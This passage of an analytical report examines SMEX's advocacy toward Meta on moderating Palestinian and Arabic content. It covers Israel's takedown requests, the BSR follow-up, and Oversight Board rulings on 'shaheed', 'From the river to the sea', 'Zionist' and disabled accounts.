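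Other changes were more substantial. In January 2024 Meta replaced its ban on "praise" of listed groups with a narrower one on "glorification". It also allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights, and stopped issuing strikes for unclear references to banned events and ideologies. It relaxed the rules for a second tier of armed groups that fight soldiers but don't intentionally target civilians, but this last change does little for someone writing about Hamas, which is in the top tier.

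Arabic dialect routing took longest. Meta was testing options in 2022 and, after studying two years of data, concluded in 2023 that routing would make moderation more precise. It launched the system in November 2024, 13 months into the war in Gaza. The system can help only with posts that reach a human reviewer, so it would make no difference to the post from Nablus if software removed it on its score alone.

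The second recommendation Meta completed in the final year concerned its special channels for outside organisations. BSR had wanted more staff and resources for them. Meta clarified which problems partners should report there and improved the reporting tools, and it says responses are now faster. SMEX has instead complained of slower replies, though its complaints cover several platforms.

Meta dropped two recommendations in December 2025. One was to tell users how a post had broken a rule, not just which rule. Meta had added detail to its notices in 43 policy areas in 2022, and planned to do the same for parts of the DOI policy in the first half of 2024. It then said it would decide by the end of 2024 whether the work was feasible, and finally set it aside for "other higher priority workstreams". SMEX's petition had asked for part of this in 2021. Without this detail, the woman in Nablus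 may learn that she broke the DOI policy but not that the word *shaheed* was the reason, so she can't write a good appeal or avoid another strike.

The other recommendation Meta dropped was to track attacks on particular groups, such as antisemitic or anti-Arab posts. Jewish organisations had complained to BSR about a rise in antisemitism in May 2021, and Meta had no figures to confirm or refute this. Without such tracking, neither Meta nor Palestinians who complain of incitement in Hebrew will have figures in the next crisis. SMEX had already endorsed ARTICLE 19's October 2024 letter, *Israel and Palestine*, which called Meta's follow-up lacklustre.

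### Israel's requests to Meta

Only recommendation 14, on government requests, was still open in December 2025. It traced back to the demand in SMEX's petition for data on the Cyber Unit.

A government can ask Meta to block a post under national law, or it can make a voluntary request and say that the post breaks Meta's own rules. If Meta agrees that the post breaks its rules, Meta removes it worldwide. Meta publishes figures on what it restricts under local law, but its general report on rule-breaking content doesn't separate removals that began with a government request from the rest. When the Oversight Board asked in 2021 about official and unofficial Israeli requests, Facebook answered that it had received no "valid legal request", a phrase that doesn't cover voluntary requests.

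SMEX and its co-signatories thought BSR had underestimated Israel's role. They wrote in 2022 that the Cyber Unit sent Meta tens of thousands of voluntary requests a year, and that Meta had historically complied with about 90%. They gave no source for the figure. BSR had published no numbers, but recommended that Meta disclose them every three or six months.

In 2021, Meta had already promised the Oversight Board five figures for each country: how many requests it received, how many pieces of content they covered, and how many of those pieces it removed under its own rules, restricted under local law or left alone. In 2022 it said the project was too large to finish that year. In 2023 it cited confidentiality obligations and gaps in its internal records, and in 2024 and 2025 it was still developing a way to collect the data.

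In April 2025, Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts on Facebook* reported, from internal Meta data supplied by whistleblowers, that the company had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests since 7 October 2023. It had removed more than 90,000 posts, taking 30 seconds on average. Only 1.3% of Israel's requests concerned users in Israel, while 21.1% concerned Egypt, 16.6% Jordan and 15.6% Palestine. In Brazil's case, 95% of requests concerned content from Brazil. Every Israeli request used the same text, which cited Israeli terrorism and privacy laws and Facebook's standards. Each request linked to an average of 15 items.

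These figures fit the signatories' earlier estimate, although they cover a different period. They don't show how many of the posts broke Meta's rules. An impartial moderator would also have removed nearly all of the posts if Israeli officials reported mostly ones that celebrated the killings of 7 October, but a 94% removal rate would be damning if they reported critics of the war. The leaked data, as published, include no sample of posts, so it isn't possible to tell which they reported.

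The speed suggests little scrutiny. The whistleblowers said that Meta removed posts reported by the Israeli government without human review, though people normally check posts that governments report. They also said that these decisions helped train Meta's moderation software, which could spread any mistakes to posts that no official had reported.

Drop Site News wrote that Israel had "directly orchestrated" a sweeping crackdown. It also estimated that Meta had removed or suppressed 38.8 million posts as it expanded automated moderation after October 2023. That figure counts actions by Meta's software, not Israeli requests. The 90,000 posts removed at Israel's request amount to about 0.2% of the total, and the article does not measure how far Israel's requests influenced the rest.

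Meta replied in June through the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It strongly disagreed with the allegations, especially those of staff bias, and said it doesn't remove content simply because a government asks (Meta, 2025). Meta said it first checks a post against its policies and, if the post breaks none, conducts a legal review and then human rights due diligence. This is consistent with the whistleblowers' account if software did the first check. The reply published by the centre contains no figures on Israel's requests. Meta said it was already transparent and cited the same two kinds of report, which omit voluntary requests.

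In March 2026 Meta marked the Oversight Board's version of the recommendation, including the one from the Al Jazeera case, as "Complete", with no further updates to come. The appendix to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that records this status also lists the company's commitment as "Implementing in Part". As evidence, Meta cites its reports on requests from EU member states and Turkish authorities, along with case studies from various countries, but no count of Israel's requests.

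## Letters, talks and Oversight Board cases after October 2023

On 13 October 2023, six days after the Hamas-led attack, Meta announced emergency measures. Two weeks later SMEX criticised them in an article headlined *From Sheikh Jarrah to Gaza*, accusing the company of continuing to censor Palestinians systematically. From then on SMEX raised its objections by joining coalitions that wrote to Meta's executives and by sending its own comments to the Oversight Board.

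### The meeting with Nick Clegg

In December 2023 members of the #StopSilencingPalestine coalition asked to meet Meta's leadership. On 22 February 2024 they spoke to Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and to Miranda Sissons and Neil Potts, a vice-president for public policy. SMEX's press release, *Palestinian and global digital rights groups bring top Meta executive* (2024), quotes staff of Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and 7amleh but doesn't say whether anyone from SMEX took part.

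SMEX signed the follow-up letter of 14 March, Access Now's *Open Letter to Meta Regarding its Response and Actions* (2024). The letter was written on behalf of 19 organisations and names ten of them. Meta replied in writing, and the coalition answered on 30 April in 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024). The statement lists no signatories, so it is safer to attribute it to the coalition than to SMEX.

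| The coalition's question | Meta's reply, as the coalition described it |
|---|---|
| What has Meta done about wrongful removals, and did it assess the risks to human rights before acting? | It has carried out "ongoing, integrated human rights due diligence throughout" |
| How has it changed its recommendation systems since 7 October? | It lowered the confidence threshold for automatically demoting posts, and has since lifted "most" temporary measures |
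| How many Arabic and Hebrew classifiers does it have, and how accurate are they? | Confidence thresholds may vary by language |
| What is it doing about incitement to genocide, especially by Israeli officials? | It named no specific action |
| How many requests has Israel made, and how many has Meta granted? | It reviews all government requests through "a consistent global process" |
| Who besides the police can ask it to preserve data? | Bodies that investigate serious crimes can, and Meta trains them to do so |

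Meta had confirmed that it lowered a threshold, but the coalition reported no figures on classifiers or on Israel's requests. The "global process" Meta linked to covers posts that may break local law, but not the voluntary requests the groups most wanted to know about. The coalition welcomed the arrangement to preserve evidence but wanted civil society groups to be able to use it too, because these groups often find a video of a possible war crime first, and Meta may delete it before an official investigator asks for it.

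The coalition's complaints about the temporary measures seem to conflict. It objected that lower thresholds would suppress posts about Palestine. But it also said it was "equally concerning" if Meta had lifted most of its safety measures during the war, and took this as a sign that Meta cared more about some users than others. Both complaints can be fair if they concern different measures. For instance, Meta could restore the normal thresholds but keep extra reviewers working on incitement. The coalition didn't say which measures it wanted Meta to keep.

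On 30 October 2024, SMEX and 11 other groups wrote to Clegg again, in a letter that ARTICLE 19 published. As in the March letter, they asked for figures on the Hebrew classifier's accuracy and full data on Israel's requests. Eight months after the meeting, the groups had gained access to senior executives but still lacked the data they needed to check what those executives told them.

### How a comment reaches the Oversight Board

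The Oversight Board takes cases from Meta and from users who have appealed to Meta without success. After choosing a case, it publishes a short description and invites comments from anyone. The comment period can be short. The Board selected a case on disabled accounts on 20 January 2026, closed comments on 3 February and published its decision on 4 June (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*, 2026).

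A panel of five members decides a case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the result. Members also question Meta and commission their own research. They may cite a comment to support their reasoning, or only to describe a view they reject.

### The dispute over *shaheed*

Meta's old rule treated calling a person on the DOI list a *shaheed* as praise, whatever else the post said. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation didn't apply, and a removal brought a severe strike, which leads to penalties faster than an ordinary one. Meta could remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road if the road was named after a listed man and its name included *shaheed*.

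The rule didn't cover the woman in Nablus, whose cousin didn't belong to an armed group. But the Board thought the rule made moderators more likely to make mistakes about people like her cousin, because it discouraged them from looking at the context.

Meta began to review the rule in 2020, could not agree internally on a new one, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023. It offered three options:

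- keep the ban
- allow the word only in posts that fell under one of the exceptions and contained no other praise or sign of violence
- allow it in any post that contained no other praise or sign of violence

The Board had nearly finished its opinion on the word *shaheed* when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication until 26 March 2024 to test the opinion against the new war. Its advice was close to the most permissive option. The Board said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person a *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has designated. Even then, it said, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

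The Board accepted that Meta had a legitimate aim in keeping terrorists off its platforms. But it judged the ban disproportionate because it removed a great deal of harmless speech, mostly by Arabic speakers and Muslims, while other rules already covered posts that glorified violence. Researchers working for the Board looked at more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after 7 October and found only two that supported Hamas. They could see only posts that were still online, though, and Meta would already have removed many of the supportive ones.

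A minority of members wanted to keep the ban or take the more cautious middle option. Some argued that terrorist groups use the word to honour killers, which can help them recruit. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on the harm the word does or on how many posts Meta wrongly removes, and preferred to err on the side of safety. Organisations such as CyberWell and Stop Antisemitism Now had raised similar fears of propaganda and violence against Jews. The Board knew of attackers who had wanted martyrdom, but it knew of no research linking use of the word to a rise in violence. The majority therefore had to weigh this unmeasured risk against the harm done by the ban, which Meta itself admitted.

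Meta first responded in May 2024, in its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024). It accepted three of the Board's seven recommendations in full and two in part, but did not yet commit to the two that would end the ban. Meta had proposed six signals of violence, including military language and references to looting, and wanted to test on real posts whether the Board's three would miss dangerous content. It also declined to publish the number of entities on the DOI list or to report the accuracy of its moderation by language.

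On 27 June SMEX called this response vague and inadequate, and took the delay as a refusal. It complained that Meta gave no timetable. Meta had raised a concern about telling neutral discussion from support in posts that show a weapon, and SMEX treated this as an excuse. On 2 July Meta announced that its test was complete. It said the three signals had caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much speech, so it would carry out both outstanding recommendations in full.

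SMEX's complaints about transparency are better supported. The Board had asked Meta to explain how it sets its thresholds. Meta said it was doing so in full, but mostly referred to pages it had already published and described how it ranks posts for human review. It also counted the recommendation on accuracy data as partly implemented and complete, but said it did not intend to collect and share the data.

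SMEX wants Meta to publish the whole DOI list. Meta told the Board that publishing it could weaken enforcement and endanger its staff, and some groups have sued after learning they were on it. Those reasons don't explain why Meta won't publish the number of names, which would put nobody at risk. Meta's only stated reason for withholding the number is that people might misinterpret it without the list.

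The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* says Meta has effectively ended the blanket ban. The Board's data team found that daily posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5% between March–August 2024 and October 2024–April 2025. Part of that increase may be due to the war, since Israel's campaign in Lebanon escalated in September 2024 and people had more deaths to write about. The figure also excludes nearly all posts by ordinary users, since few reach 50,000 views.

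### "From the river to the sea"

In November 2023 three Facebook users posted the phrase "From the river to the sea", which refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean Sea, an area that includes Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. One of them posted it in an image of floating watermelon slices that drew about 8 million views and reports from 937 users. Meta left all three items up, and people who had reported them appealed to the Oversight Board.

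People who hear "From the river to the sea" as a call for violence have a serious argument. Hamas's 1988 charter called for the destruction of Israel, and its 2017 charter adopted the phrase. A Palestinian state covering all the land between the river and the sea would mean the end of the Jewish state, and some who use the slogan openly call for removing the Jews who live there. After 7 October, many Jews had just watched an armed group try to carry out such a programme, so they could reasonably take the words as approval of the killings. The Anti-Defamation League and the American Jewish Committee were among the groups that made similar arguments to the Oversight Board. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives voted 377 to 44 to condemn the phrase as an antisemitic call to arms.

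SMEX told the Board that "From the river to the sea" expresses Palestinians' hopes for self-determination and equal rights, and that some people use it simply to affirm a place and its history. The phrase is older than Hamas. Some Palestinians point to the 1977 platform of Likud, Israel's ruling party, which claimed sole Israeli sovereignty over the same land.

On 4 September 2024, the Oversight Board agreed in *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* that all three items should stay up. None called for violence, excluded anyone or mentioned Hamas, and each contained signs of solidarity with Palestinians. The majority also rejected banning the phrase, presuming that posts containing it should be removed, or even using it to trigger a review. It said Meta should act when something else in the post shows support for violence. One commenter, the law professor Yuval Shany, gave the example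 of someone adding "go back to Poland".

A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless a post clearly signals otherwise. These members thought the phrase was no longer ambiguous after 7 October. SMEX reported that they wanted to ban any mention "regardless of context", but they had proposed an exception and would have kept these three posts up. The exception may have been narrow, though. Board member Emi Palmor told readers of the Israeli business site CTech that the minority would allow the phrase only in posts with an explicit disclaimer.

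Both sides would remove a post that openly praises the attack, but they disagree about a post that contains only the slogan. The Board's researchers counted 82,082 uses of the English phrase on public Facebook pages, groups and accounts in roughly the six months after 7 October, compared with 1,400 in the six months before. They found no posts that explicitly supported the attack or called for the death of Jews. But Meta may have removed such posts before the researchers looked, and a search for explicit support can't detect the coded support that worried the minority. Either way, the minority's rule would have required many thousands of protesters to explain what they meant by the slogan, and software would often have had to judge whether the explanation was good enough.

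### The word "Zionist"

In February 2024 Meta was considering whether to remove more posts that attack "Zionists". SMEX was one of 73 organisations that urged it not to. Fight for the Future (2024), an American digital-rights group, later argued in its own comment to the Board that people in both this dispute and the one over the slogan were treating opposition to Zionism as hatred of Jews.

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would remove attacks on "Zionists" that were not explicitly about the political movement and that used antisemitic stereotypes, dehumanised people or called for harm to Jews or Israelis. It reasoned that people sometimes use the word to mean Jews or Israelis, so a rule that protected only people called "Jews" would be easy to get around. Users could still call Zionism a racist ideology, but Meta would remove claims that Zionists control the media.

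SMEX and its allies had failed to prevent wider removals, but Meta did not impose the ban suggested by SMEX's February headline, *Meta Contemplates Banning the Use of the Term "Zionist"*. Under the new rule, as under the Board's solution for *shaheed*, Meta doesn't decide on the word alone but looks for other elements in the post. That approach reduced removals for *shaheed* but increased them for "Zionist". The 73 groups still had reason to worry about mistakes, because moderators must now distinguish an old conspiracy theory about Jewish control of the press from a complaint that a particular pro-Israel lobby group has influenced a newspaper's coverage.

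### The claim of two victories

In its annual report for 2024, SMEX credits the MENA Alliance for Digital Rights with "two significant victories" at the Board, over *shaheed* and the slogan. The alliance had argued for both outcomes, but it is much harder to show that it caused them.

Meta had doubted its own rule on *shaheed* for three years before it asked the Board, and one of the options it gave the Board was close to the one the Board chose. The Board received 101 comments, and many made the same case as SMEX's. It cited SMEX's comment for several points, including that *shaheed* is also a personal name and that people use it for victims of terrorism. For the second point it also cited the government of New Zealand, which had used the word for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosques. SMEX's is the only comment the Board cites for the argument that the ban could work against its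 own purpose by removing posts that discuss and oppose terrorism, which may be SMEX's most distinctive contribution.

The Board received 2,412 comments in the slogan case and cited SMEX three times. It also repeatedly cited the Anti-Defamation League, whose position it rejected, so a citation shows only that members considered an argument. The ruling didn't change Meta's practice, because the company had already decided that the phrase alone broke no rule. But it did make a future ban less likely, which matters when governments and advocacy groups are asking for one. At the time, SMEX called the ruling "a modest yet important win", which was more accurate than the description in its annual report.

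### Looser rules in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, replaced it with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Within two days SMEX warned that the changes endangered people online in its region and beyond. SMEX had spent years asking Meta to remove less, and part of the package could have that effect, because Zuckerberg also promised higher confidence thresholds. If Meta raised its threshold from 80% to 90%, the post from Nablus, which scored 85%, would stay up.

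The two positions are compatible in principle, since SMEX can object to over-enforcement while wanting Meta to keep its rules against hate speech and apply them accurately. SMEX has also complained for years about incitement that Meta leaves up. It asks for more moderators who know the dialect and for better classifiers, which would reduce both kinds of error.

If accuracy stays the same, fewer wrongful removals mean more abuse stays up, and SMEX doesn't say how much more it would accept. In a 2026 submission to the Board, SMEX criticises the end of fact-checking and the looser rules but doesn't mention the higher threshold, the change most likely to help the people whose posts it defends.

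SMEX also argues there that preventing offence is not a legitimate reason to restrict speech, so its objection to the looser rules depends on showing that they permit speech likely to cause real harm. As evidence, it mentions crimes against women and LGBTQ influencers in Iraq and elsewhere in the region. The Iraqi killing it links to happened in 2024, before the rules were loosened, so it can only illustrate the danger these people already faced.

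### Disabled accounts

SMEX wrote that submission for the Board's first case about a permanently disabled account. The Board's announcement left out what the posts said and which country the user was in, and SMEX complained that it could not tell whether the ban was justified. It concentrated on procedure, arguing that Meta should always notify users and give reasons, and that every user should be able to have the decision reviewed by a person who did not make it, however serious the violation.

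SMEX, itself a Trusted Partner, added that Meta had not replied to several of its escalations in 2025 and that some accounts had stayed suspended indefinitely. But according to the Board's annual report, Meta resolved 81% of Trusted Partners' cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier. Both accounts may be true, since SMEX was describing a later year and only its own cases.

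In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban on a user with more than 70,000 Instagram followers. The user had twice posted a journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew.

The Board was much more critical of Meta's procedures. Meta says on one page that a user may face a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and on another that it takes ten. On Instagram, the only penalty short of a permanent ban is a block on broadcasting live, which many users never do. The Board wanted intermediate penalties, clear reasons for each decision and a fair appeal.

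SMEX welcomed the decision and said it incorporated many of SMEX's recommendations. The decision does overlap with them, especially on notices and appeals. But the Board received more than 750 comments, many from users who had lost accounts without an explanation or a working appeal, so it would have heard these complaints without SMEX. SMEX had also demanded human review in every case, while the Board asked companies to prioritize it in "edge cases". SMEX refers to five categories of recommendations to Meta, but the Board treated the case as a pilot and issued only general principles for the industry. Meta therefore has no formal recommendations to answer until the Board rules on another account.
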